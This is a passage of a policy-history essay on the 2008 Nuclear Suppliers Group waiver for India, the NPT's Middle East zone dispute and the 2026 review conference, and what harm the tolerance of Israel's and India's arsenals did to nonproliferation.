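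Singh went ahead, and the left-wing parties withdrew their support on 9 July. On 22 July the government survived a confidence vote, during which one member of parliament emptied a suitcase of rupees in the chamber and said the money was a bribe to vote for Singh. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement by consensus on 1 August.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described India's safeguards agreement as an umbrella. India chooses which facilities to put under safeguards, and adds each one by notifying the agency and listing it in an annex, so the two sides do not have to negotiate a new agreement for each reactor.

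The preamble repeats the phrase about corrective measures. Anil Kakodkar, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, described them as "unspecified sovereign actions", which worried people who thought India might withdraw a reactor from inspection. ElBaradei replied that the agreement's specific termination clauses override its general language. His reading is stronger because a preamble ordinarily guides how the later clauses are interpreted and does not cancel them. The agreement came into force in May 2009.

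### The bargaining in Vienna

The NSG decides by consensus, a rule that appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), so Ireland, which had no nuclear power stations, had the same veto as Russia.

The United States had circulated a draft in 2006 that would have allowed a sale only if the supplier was satisfied that India was still meeting all its commitments. After consulting India, the United States removed that condition and submitted the weaker version in August 2008. The members first discussed it in Vienna on 21 and 22 August.

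Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland spoke there as a group. They did not oppose an exemption in their opening statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. They accepted India's need for energy and said their amendments drew on ideas already in Security Council resolutions and members' own laws. Members proposed more than fifty amendments in all, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008).

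U.S. Embassy Wellington's cable *New Zealand has Conditions for Us-India Deal* (2008) details one country's demands. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, told the American ambassador that other countries had abandoned nuclear programs to join the NPT, and that exempting India risked a double standard. The first of his five conditions was that every supplier should adopt the Hyde Act's penalty for an Indian nuclear test. Goff expected the Americans to sympathize, since he suspected that France and Russia would otherwise put business first. The embassy also thought it would be political suicide for him to look soft on nonproliferation with an election coming.

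The holdouts were asking other countries to accept a rule that Congress had already imposed on American companies. The Bush administration had reason to want that too, but India insisted on a waiver without conditions and might have walked away. According to Varadarajan's *Thirty words that saved the day* (2008), Washington pressed India to accept tougher language after the August meeting, and Indian officials refused. Russia and France also opposed automatic termination, because they did not want a committee to make such a large decision for them. Automatic termination had no chance of consensus with India and two of the largest exporters against it.

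When the NSG met again on 4 September, the members still resisting the exemption had a new argument. Two days earlier Howard Berman, chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, had released the State Department's confidential answers to questions about the deal. The answers showed that America's fuel promises would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should settle for less than American policy.

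The outcome of the talks depended on a statement that India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued on 5 September. Germany, which chaired the meeting, had been asking for one for at least a month. The *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) reaffirmed India's "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and its promise not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that all of this was existing policy. The day before Mukherjee's statement, a spokesman for Singh's party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its interests required it.

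But the statement gave reluctant governments something in writing. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested that the waiver refer to it, and India agreed after some hesitation. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, then told reporters that India had given a written assurance and that her government's most serious concerns "have been addressed to a significant degree", according to Rediff's *Statement on moratorium convinced New Zealand* (2008).

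American pressure overcame the remaining resistance. Before the September meeting, Mulford had invited the New Delhi ambassadors of the six likely holdouts to what he privately called "The Recalcitrants' Lunch". (He remembers Sweden and Denmark among the six, but the joint statement lists Norway and Switzerland instead.) He gave each ambassador a summary of their country's growing trade and investment with India. He said the United States would not punish anyone, but he had no doubt that India would harshly punish any country that sabotaged the deal. He expected the ambassadors to send panicked messages to their capitals that afternoon, addressed to officials far senior to the arms control officials who usually handled NSG business.

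During the meeting, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign governments. Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (2008) quotes a European diplomat as saying that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". His government agreed very reluctantly, and mainly because other members had given assurances in the side meetings that none of them currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that all would consider India's record before approving a sale.

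The consensus rule gave each small state a veto, but the last one to use it would take all the blame. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that the holdouts were a problem as long as they stayed together, and that none of them wanted to be "the last man standing". The Netherlands and Norway gave way on Friday, 5 September, and Switzerland by about one in the morning. Japan, China, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand followed before noon on Saturday. Ireland's government later explained that a very large majority of members, including several of its usual allies, were moving towards the waiver and that ElBaradei supported the deal, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*.

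China's role is less clear. Diplomats told Varadarajan (*China 'overestimated' the strength of India's critics at NSG*, 2008) that China quietly supported the six, proposed many small changes and then asked for more time. China also suggested wording that might have let other countries, meaning Pakistan, seek a similar waiver, but nearly every member, including the six, rejected it. A diplomat from one of the six thought China hoped others would block the deal and take the blame. Another European thought China was merely annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it sooner. Bush reportedly called President Hu Jintao that night, and China told India directly that it would support the waiver.

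A diplomat told Reuters that complete silence followed the decision.

### What the waiver permits

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) is about two pages long. Its second paragraph lists the steps India has "voluntarily taken", which closely follow Singh's 2005 promises. The third paragraph allows members to sell India nuclear items "notwithstanding" three parts of the guidelines: paragraph 4(a), which requires comprehensive safeguards; 4(b), which allows exceptions only for safety; and 4(c), which spares contracts older than the 1992 rule. A parallel clause covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

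The waiver covers only goods for peaceful purposes and for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, so it does not allow members to supply the eight power reactors that India kept outside safeguards. The other guidelines still apply, including the one that requires a supplier to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to proliferation. For enrichment and reprocessing technology, the waiver refers to the existing guidelines, which call for "restraint" but do not ban sales. Members must tell one another at each full meeting which transfers to India they have approved, and the text invites them to share information about their agreements with India. The chairman is to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them.

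If India tested a weapon, the waiver and paragraph 16 of the guidelines would work together as follows:

1. Any member could say that circumstances required consultations, and the members would then have to meet.
2. While they talked, each supplier "should also consider" suspending its sales.
3. The members should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with India.

The last step needs consensus, so one friendly supplier could prevent a joint cutoff. But that supplier could not make other members keep selling, because the waiver says only that members "may" trade with India.

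Governments disagreed about what they had agreed to. The policies in the third paragraph are "based on" India's commitments, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008", which the countries that had held out against the exemption took to mean that a test would remove the basis for trade. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested. Japan said the "logical consequence" of a test would be to end trade, according to Kimball (2008), director of the Arms Control Association, and Ireland took a similar position. But the sentence about India's commitments also includes the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Argentina and Brazil had asked for this phrase because they did not want to endorse limits on enrichment technology, and Indian officials believed it also loosened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

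The text better supports India's position, since the members discussed an automatic penalty and left it out. The national statements are better evidence of how those three governments would probably behave than of what the text means. Japan could act on its reading because its companies make reactor components, while Ireland and New Zealand had little to withhold.

New Zealand's five conditions are a fair measure of what the holdouts achieved:

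| What New Zealand wanted | What the waiver contains |
|---|---|
| The Hyde Act's penalty for a test, extended to all suppliers | A duty to meet if any member asks; a joint cutoff needs consensus |
| An Additional Protocol before any sales | India's commitment to sign one; sales need not wait |
| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology | The existing call for restraint |
| A review and reporting mechanism, perhaps every two years | Reports of approved transfers at each full meeting; no scheduled review of India's conduct |
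| The return of supplies to all NSG countries if India ended safeguards | Nothing; the guidelines' own provision on returning goods is in paragraph 4(a), which the waiver sets aside |

They came closest to getting what they wanted on reporting. They got the restriction they wanted on enrichment and reprocessing later, in 2011, when the NSG agreed that buyers of the technology must belong to the NPT.

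### The last vote in Congress

Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September 2008. The law required Congress to wait thirty days of continuous session before voting, but fewer than thirty such days remained before the election. Berman objected that the waiver lacked the Hyde Act's conditions, but he agreed to hurry after Rice promised to give "highest priority" at the NSG's next meeting to a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT.

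Bush certified that India had filed its declaration of civil facilities with the IAEA, but an agency spokeswoman told the Arms Control Association on 18 September that India had "not yet" done so. India had sent only a copy of its separation plan. Congress therefore barred export licenses until a president certified that the declaration was consistent with the plan, which Barack Obama did in February 2010.

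The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. Two senators proposed an amendment stating that it was American policy to end nuclear trade with India if it tested again. Their colleagues rejected the amendment as unnecessary, and Senator Richard Lugar said that after a test "the 123 agreement is over". The agreement came into force on 6 December 2008.

### The case for the exemption

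Supporters argued that the exemption brought India closer to the rules. Srivastava called continuing to ask India to join the NPT a dead end, because the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear-weapon state and India would not disarm. He thought it better to separate the weapons complex and inspect the rest. He expected safeguards to cover about 90 percent of India's facilities in time, since future power reactors would be civilian. That forecast depended on India, which had kept the right to decide which reactors were civilian. Still, bringing eight more reactors under inspection was a real gain after forty years of asking India to sign the treaty had produced none.

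The Bush administration also promoted the deal as a way to reduce India's carbon dioxide emissions, and Mulford warned that India could become the world's largest polluter if it fueled its growth with coal. India did need more power, but its 15 working reactors produced only 2.8 percent of its electricity when it published the separation plan. Even a several-fold increase would have left it relying mostly on other fuels.

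The third reason was China, which the 2005 joint statement does not mention. Mulford writes that the deal led the United States and India towards working together to offset Chinese power. He points out that their trade grew from around $25 billion in 2007 to nearly $130 billion in 2023, and that defense trade rose from near zero in 2005 to over $20 billion by 2020. India's economic growth would have produced much of the ordinary trade anyway. The growth in defense trade is better evidence for his view, because American sanctions after the 1998 tests had left India wary of relying on American weapons, and the nuclear deal removed a large grievance.

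Critics predicted that the exemption would weaken the NPT and help India build more bombs. But if the supporters were right about China, they could consider the deal a success even without India ever buying an American reactor.

### The trade that followed

France signed a nuclear agreement with India within four weeks of the waiver, and Russia signed one in December 2008. Uranium began to arrive soon afterwards. The French company Areva supplied 300 tons, and Kazakhstan agreed to sell ore concentrate. Russia contracted to supply fuel and, according to the Congressional Research Service, promised to keep supplying it even if its agreement with India ended. Canada, which had supplied CIRUS, signed a cooperation agreement in June 2010.

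Reactors were much harder to sell. In September 2008 India told the United States that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity from American suppliers, more than three times the capacity of its working reactors when it published the separation plan. The French company Areva discussed building up to six reactors. By the middle of 2012 neither American nor French companies had started building any, and the Russian reactors at Kudankulam dated from before the waiver.

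The main obstacle was the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which India's parliament passed in August 2010. It made reactor suppliers, as well as the operator, liable for damage from an accident. International practice generally puts the liability on the operator alone, and American, French and Russian companies did not want to risk an enormous bill for a plant that someone else ran. India signed an international convention on nuclear compensation that October, but American officials doubted that the law was consistent with it, and regulations issued in 2011 did not satisfy them. Westinghouse reached an agreement in June 2012, but only to negotiate preliminary work. In 2024 Mulford conceded that after fifteen years the two countries had "not realized their full potential" in commercial nuclear energy.

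The American and Indian governments both changed their rules in 2025. In January the US Commerce Department removed three Indian nuclear organizations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from its list of foreign bodies subject to special export restrictions. In March the Energy Department allowed the American company Holtec to share small-reactor technology with three private companies in India. Private companies had been excluded from the trade because India's assurances to the United States about passing technology on covered only state-owned bodies.

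India made the larger change in December 2025, when parliament passed the SHANTI Act to replace both the 2010 liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962. Private companies may now build and run nuclear power stations under license. An operator can recover damages from a supplier only if a written contract gives it that right or if it can prove that someone caused the accident on purpose. Defective equipment alone is no longer sufficient grounds.

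## What harm did tolerating Israel's program do?

No government ever had to vote on Israel's bomb, whereas 45 voted on India's exemption. Governments that objected to Israel's bomb complained at the NPT's review conferences, held roughly every five years, where members try to agree by consensus on how well the treaty is working. Much of the harm that critics attribute to American tolerance appears in the records of those conferences.

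### The price of a permanent treaty

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. Article X required its members to decide by majority in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The United States wanted to make it permanent, but Egypt and other Arab governments did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while Israel had made no such commitment.

They settled for a resolution on the Middle East, which the conference adopted together with the extension. It called on every state in the region to join the treaty, accept comprehensive safeguards, and take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It did not name Israel. Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Djibouti were also outside the treaty then, but all three had joined by 1997. The members named Israel at their next conference, in 2000.

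Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has traced the idea of the zone to a 1974 General Assembly resolution sponsored by Egypt and Iran, according to AmeriNews. In 1995, the sponsors were for the first time the United States, Britain and Russia. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister, stressed this in an interview with Nosenko (2026), in *The Middle East and the NPT*, and called the nuclear-weapon states "delinquent" for doing so little about the zone since.

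Rauf, who belonged to Canada's delegation at the time, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that the resolution was an essential part of the package that persuaded Arab members to accept the treaty's indefinite extension. In May 2026, Egypt's delegate made the narrower claim that the resolution was the basis for extending the treaty "without a vote" (United Nations meeting transcript, *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*, 2026).

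The United States would have won a vote on indefinite extension without the resolution, because more than a hundred governments, a clear majority, had already signed a Canadian proposal for it. The resolution secured consensus, which was worth having because a permanent treaty that most of a region had voted against would have been weaker. But the extension does not lapse if the zone is never created, and Arab governments had no way to take back their consent.

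### The conference that never met

In 2010 the members finally agreed on a date for a conference on the zone. The UN secretary-general and the three sponsors would convene it in 2012, and all the states of the Middle East were to attend. Any arrangements would require the free agreement of the region's governments. Egypt had the promise of a meeting at which Israel would discuss the subject, but Israel was not an NPT member and had agreed to nothing. President Obama welcomed the 2010 document but objected the same day that it singled out Israel.

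Finland offered to host the conference, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent a year consulting governments. In November 2012 the State Department announced that the conference could not take place because of conditions in the region and because governments there had not agreed on terms. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting the following spring in protest. Israeli and Arab officials met informally in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014. Israel wanted to discuss regional security as a whole, while the Arab governments wanted to discuss only weapons of mass destruction.

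At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and its allies tried to stop the sponsors from postponing the meeting again. The final draft would have required the secretary-general to convene it by 1 March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada refused to accept this. Rose Gottemoeller, the senior American delegate, objected to the deadline as arbitrary and blamed Egypt in particular for insisting on unworkable conditions. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, say simply that the United States blocked consensus.

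The whole document failed along with the deadline, including passages on disarmament and inspections that had nothing to do with the Middle East. The United States had given up an agreement among some 190 members so that Israel, a non-member, would not face a meeting on terms it had not accepted. It is less clear how much the members lost, because Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the quarrel over the Middle East hid widespread disappointment with a weak draft.

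Arab governments then pursued the zone through the UN General Assembly instead of the NPT. In 2018 the Assembly told the secretary-general to convene a one-week conference on the zone no later than 2019, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Assembly had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone without a vote every year since 1980, but in 2018 the United States and Israel broke that consensus. Egypt complains about the break without naming the two states.

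The new conference had met six times by the end of 2025. Delegates from Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had formal credentials at the sixth session (United Nations (2026)). Israel and the United States have boycotted the conference, but Elbahtimy thinks it has made the NPT's debates on the Middle East somewhat less heated (*10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference*). The 2022 review conference supports this view, since it failed because Russia objected to mentions of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, rather than over the Middle East.

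### What Israel had to do with the failure of 2026

The 2026 review conference opened on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran in less than a year. Israel was absent because it is not a member.

Support for the zone was broad. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) lists the European Union, the Nordic countries, China and Russia among those that called for it, along with the Arab, African and non-aligned groups. Syria wanted other governments to push Israel to attend the conference on the zone. Palestine's delegate said that those who exclude themselves "cannot blame others for their so-called exclusion".

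On 4 May Libya's delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, complained of attempts to overlook proliferation by "friendly states" and of Israel's "policy of ambiguity". He also accused some nuclear-weapon states of helping Israel's program in breach of Article I. That accusation is weak when applied to Dimona's origins, because France supplied the reactor before the treaty existed and did not join it until 1992.

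Egypt wanted the conference to adopt specific measures for carrying out the 1995 resolution, according to UNIDIR's *Statement by Egypt at the Sixth Session of the Conference*. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave the resolution its own section in his first draft. Arab states and Iran also sought an explicit obligation for Israel to accept comprehensive safeguards, which the United States resisted. Rauf compared the successive drafts and found that the last one reduced the reference to Israel's obligations to "near-invisibility" and made the three sponsors' responsibilities vague.

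These cuts could have given the Arab states a reason to block an agreement over Israel. But on 18 May, before the final cuts, their spokesman told the other members that Viet's drafts offered the best route to consensus, and that adopting a substantive and balanced document was "our definition of success", according to a transcript of the session (United Nations (2026)). At the close, the Arab Group complained that the text reflected none of its core demands, so it might still have objected if Viet had put the document forward for adoption.

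Viet never did, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on paragraph 15, which included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the Americans insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran refused, and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. Elbahtimy thinks that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the document. Rauf calls the paragraph only the trigger and puts more blame on the nuclear-weapon states' refusal to make disarmament commitments.

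Sethi (2026), in *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026*, noted that American and European commentators quickly blamed Iran. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, blamed the United States, Western governments and Israel, according to Dawn's *Iran's Gharibabadi blames US and Israel for failure of non-proliferation talks* (2026). Each had reasons to blame someone else, but their accounts agree that the final quarrel was about Iran.

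Israel therefore mattered at the 2026 review conference mainly because it had attacked Iran. Its arsenal made the attacks harder to justify. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Iran's delegate complained in his closing statement that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his own. But Israel could have bombed the same sites and set off much the same argument over paragraph 15 even if it had no nuclear weapons.

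Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Egypt rejects any suggestion that they are the wrong place to discuss the Middle East. History supports Egypt's position, because the NPT's members adopted the 1995 resolution at a review conference, at the request of the three governments that sponsored it. But of the three deadlocks, only the one in 2015 can fairly be attributed to Israel's status.

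### Complaints and choices

Arab governments and Iran use the double standard for different purposes. Egypt uses it to resist new duties. In May 2026 its delegate argued that the main weakness of the nonproliferation system was the states outside it, above all Israel, and that making the Additional Protocol compulsory would violate the treaty. Kuwait's delegate called Israel's uninspected program an "unacceptable exceptional situation" that damaged the treaty's credibility. In the speeches where they criticized Israel, Kuwait and the Arab Group also told Iran to cooperate with inspectors.

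The argument is weakest when Iran uses it to answer accusations about its own conduct. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to answer questions about undeclared nuclear material. Pointing to Israel's behavior does not answer those questions. But Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and Mukhatzhanova (2026) observes in *War in the Middle East* that this leaves room to argue that Iran never had much chance to comply.

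Thirty years of such speeches are good evidence of resentment, but they do not show that any government sought a bomb because the United States ignored Israel's.

Egypt is the hardest case for anyone who thinks tolerating Israel's program did harm. It signed the NPT in 1968 but put off ratifying for more than twelve years, largely because Israel had not signed. President Anwar Sadat ratified it in 1981, even though Egypt had known about Dimona for two decades and newspapers had been reporting on an Israeli bomb since 1970. He had made peace with Israel in 1979 and wanted nuclear power stations, which foreign suppliers were unlikely to sell him unless Egypt ratified.

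The double standard has probably had more effect on Egypt's attitude to other agreements. Egypt has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified the nuclear test ban or accepted an Additional Protocol, and its diplomats have linked these refusals to Israel. Israel may not be the whole explanation, since Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s and may have wanted to keep its options open. Still, the refusals leave inspectors with less access.

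Iraq comes closest to supporting the critics. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb partly to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war for lost territory. He also worried about Iran and hoped to lead the Arab world. Israel's bomb was clearly one of his motives, but it would have posed the same military problem for him even if Washington had repeatedly denounced it.

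Muammar Qaddafi of Libya also talked about an Arab answer to Israel. He bought enrichment equipment from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network in the late 1990s, then gave up his nuclear weapons program in December 2003 in exchange for better relations with the United States and Britain. Israel's arsenal and America's silence about it may have added to his interest in a bomb, but neither had changed since he started, so they cannot explain why he gave up the program.

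Iran revived its nuclear program in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq was attacking Iranian soldiers with chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, the year the United States overthrew Saddam. The IAEA found no credible indications of such work after 2009, according to Reaching Critical Will. Mukhatzhanova thinks the recent wars may have made Iran's leaders more determined to get a bomb in the long run. If she is right, fear of another attack would be enough to motivate them, whatever they thought about the fairness of tolerating Israel's program.

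### The case for silence

Defenders of the 1969 understanding can argue that it prevented a good deal of harm. In 1966 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt threatened a preventive war if Israel built nuclear weapons. An Israeli announcement would have forced him or his successors to fight, start their own bomb program, or back down in front of their people. While Israel stayed silent, they could treat its bomb as unproven. Kissinger reasoned similarly in 1969.

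South Asia shows what the alternative might have looked like. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan's government, under heavy public pressure to respond, held its own tests before the end of the month. The Middle East saw no such exchange of tests. Even the suspicious flash of 1979 did not start an arms race, perhaps because nobody could prove whose it was.

The treaty also kept gaining members. Libya joined in 1975, Egypt in 1981 and Saudi Arabia in 1988, and eventually every Arab state did. In 1969 American officials had feared that Arab states would stay out if Israel openly refused to sign, and for years Israel avoided refusing openly. Israeli officials say that Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all pursued secret nuclear work while they were members, so Israel's absence was not the region's only problem.

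This is a serious argument, but Israel's silence may not be the only reason Arab states did not build bombs. Most of them lacked the scientists and plants to do so. Egypt has received large amounts of American aid since its peace with Israel, and Saudi Arabia has relied on American protection. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Pakistan could respond to India's tests within weeks only because it already had weapons to test.

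The silence has also been broken at least twice. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appeared to include Israel in a list of nuclear-armed states, a remark that the Non-Aligned Movement still cites as a public admission. No Arab government left the treaty either time, and Saudi Arabia joined two years after Vanunu's disclosures. Perhaps only a formal announcement would have forced Arab governments to react, but nobody can test that because Israel has never made one.

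### What silence postponed

Critics reply that silence only delayed the harm. The best evidence is the regional arms control talks that began in 1992 as part of the Arab-Israeli peace process. Diplomats had been discussing modest non-nuclear steps, such as giving notice of military exercises and setting up communications centers. Egypt insisted on putting Israel's nuclear program on the agenda, but Israel would not discuss it before there was a general peace. This disagreement ended the talks in 1995, and both sides lost the non-nuclear measures.

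Israel has accepted no ceiling on its arsenal and no international inspection of its nuclear site at Dimona, and it does not attend the only standing conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Its silence about the bomb is part of the reason. It can hardly negotiate limits on weapons it will not admit to having, and the United States, its closest ally, can hardly propose them. But Israel also insists that regional peace come first, which would have been an obstacle even if it had announced its bomb.

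Elbahtimy argues that treaties depend on their members' continued acceptance and investment as well as on their legal text. If he is right, the unkept promises of 1995 and 2010 may have weakened the NPT even though no Arab government has left it. That is plausible, but hard to measure. Arab members still report to inspectors, attend conferences and ask for the same zone.

### Separating tolerance from the bomb itself

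Much of this harm would exist even if every American president since Nixon had protested against Israel's weapons. Arab governments would still live beside an arsenal of the kind they had renounced, and Saddam would still have wanted to offset it. The United States went further than protest with India and Pakistan by imposing sanctions, but both kept their bombs.

The harm caused by tolerance itself is narrower. By 1970 the United States had stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT, but in 1995 it sponsored a resolution calling on every state in the region to join. It could not honor both its private understanding with Israel and the public resolution, and when Egypt tried to enforce the resolution in 2015, the United States protected Israel. As a result, the United States lost credibility with Arab members, and the NPT's members failed to agree on a document that year. Tolerance may also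 partly explain Egypt's refusal to join other treaties. Even so, the United States might have defended a close ally in the same way without a private understanding.

Whether the harm was larger than this depends on whether pressure would have worked in 1969. Nixon never used the jets as leverage, so this was not tested. If the Pentagon was right that pressure probably would have worked, tolerance is partly responsible for the size of Israel's arsenal, and perhaps for its existence, although Israel may already have had its first bombs by then. If Kissinger was right that Washington could not control the program, the United States gave up little except its consistency.

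## What harm did India's exemption do?

Critics of India's exemption wrote down what they expected to go wrong, and enough time has passed to check most of it. The fullest list is in Einhorn's *The U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Deal* (2006), testimony that a former assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation gave to the Senate. He and other critics made five main predictions:

- India would import fuel for its power stations, save its own uranium for bombs and enlarge its arsenal.
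- Pakistan would build faster to keep up.
- Other suppliers would make exceptions for their own friends.
- More states would seek the bomb, because they would expect the United States to accept it in the end.
- Iran would be harder to restrain.

Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated with North Korea for the Clinton administration, was blunter. He said the deal would "open the door to the true proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Cirincione's *The very dangerous nuclear deal with India*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association repeatedly made the argument about uranium, the easiest of the five to check with numbers.

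### How imported fuel could become bombs

Most of India's reactors run on natural uranium, and Indian ore is scarce and poor. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006), two Pakistani and two Indian physicists calculated how much of it imports would release for military use. Their reasoning went as follows, with all quantities per year:

1. India needed about 475 tons of its own uranium. Power reactors took 430 tons, the two reactors that made plutonium for weapons took 35, and enrichment took 10. The mines produced less than 300 tons, and the old stocks that covered the gap would run out by about 2007.
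2. Once India had carried out its separation plan in 2014, ten reactors that had depended on Indian uranium would be under inspection and could burn imported fuel instead. This would release about 300 tons, roughly what all of India's mines were producing.
3. The eight uninspected power reactors and the weapons program would still need about 375 tons. If new mines raised production to between 450 and 500 tons, India would have 75 to 125 tons left over.
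4. India could spend the surplus on running an uninspected power reactor to make bomb material. Operators would take the fuel out early, before less useful forms of plutonium built up in it. A 220-megawatt reactor run this way would use about 190 tons more than usual and produce up to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium.
5. The surplus would cover only part of those 190 tons, so the physicists put the likely gain at 60 to 100 kilograms. At 5 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for 12 to 20 extra warheads.

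*The US-India Nuclear Deal* (Meier 2006) gave a much higher figure, citing an early draft of the same study to warn that production could rise from seven warheads a year to 40 or 50. India could make about that many if it used one power reactor entirely for the weapons program. Rajaraman, one of the four physicists, showed in *The India-US Nuclear Deal and its Implications for Indian Nuclear Capability* that India could come close to that output by reusing leftover uranium from that reactor in the other seven. But the new mines would have to supply enough uranium, the refueling machines would have to work much faster than normal, and the reprocessing plants would have to keep up.

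Rajaraman did not think India would try. It already had about 500 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for 100 bombs, and he thought a couple of dozen bombs would deter any rational enemy. He did blame his government for alarming people by keeping eight power reactors and the breeder program away from inspectors on grounds of national security. But K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of the National Security Advisory Board, wrote in December 2005 that India should list as many reactors as possible as civilian and save its own uranium for weapons.

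### What India built

India's arsenal did grow. In the table below, the estimates for 2008 and those after 2016 come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, including India's 2024 figure, which is from Kristensen and Korda's *Indian nuclear forces*. The 2016 estimates come from Ghoshroy's *Taking stock* (2016).

| Estimated warheads | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 60–70 | About 60 |
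| 2016 | 110–120 | 110–130 |
| 2024 | About 172 | About 170 |
| 2026 | About 190 | About 170 |

India therefore added about seven warheads a year after the exemption, the same rate Meier gave for the period before it. If India had used its surplus uranium as the physicists feared, it could have made enough extra plutonium for another 140 to 240 warheads between 2014 and 2026.

Estimates of India's plutonium lead to the same conclusion. Eastern Eye reports that the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that India had produced about 730 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by early 2026, give or take 170. That is up from 500 kilograms in 2006, a rise of about 12 kilograms a year. Even the top of the range would mean a rise of only 20 kilograms a year, about what the physicists expected Dhruva, India's main reactor for weapons plutonium, to produce on its own.

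These estimates could miss a power reactor that India ran secretly for weapons, because outsiders calculate them largely from what they know about the reactors that India openly uses for that purpose. But The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) explains that the warhead count also draws on India's missiles, aircraft and submarines. A secret surge of 200 warheads is unlikely, since India would need something to carry them.

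Alarming estimates of how many bombs India could build have often been mistaken for estimates of how many it has. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that India had enough material for 2,000 bombs, a figure that the Carnegie Endowment traced to a 2014 assessment by the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed. Most of the 2,000 came from 15 tons of reactor-grade plutonium, at 8 kilograms a bomb. Reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb, but it is a poor choice for a country that can make weapons-grade plutonium. The separation plan also reduced how much India could add to this stock. The physicists expected the annual output of reactor-grade plutonium from uninspected power reactors to fall from about 2,000 kilograms in 2007 to 1,250 after 2014.

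India probably would not have built many fewer bombs without imported fuel. Its two weapons reactors needed only 35 tons of uranium out of nearly 300, and India could have supplied them first and let its power stations run below capacity, as some already did. A shortage would therefore have reduced electricity output long before it limited warhead production.

Einhorn's better complaint was that the United States got no limit on India's arsenal in return. The Bush administration asked India to stop making bomb material, and India refused. It then asked for inspections at most Indian facilities, including the breeder reactors, and gave up on that too. The physicists thought the large breeder under construction near Madras could produce about 135 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, more than the freed uranium was likely to yield. India expected to finish it in 2010 but began loading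 fuel only in March 2024. The breeder would have been closed to inspectors even without the exemption, but the negotiations were the best chance to change that.

### Pakistan's response

Pakistan's arsenal roughly doubled between 2008 and 2016, so the prediction that it would build weapons faster seemed right for a while. Pakistan's nuclear command had reportedly met to assess the deal as early as 2006. But Kristensen and Korda judge that the stockpile did not grow in 2025.

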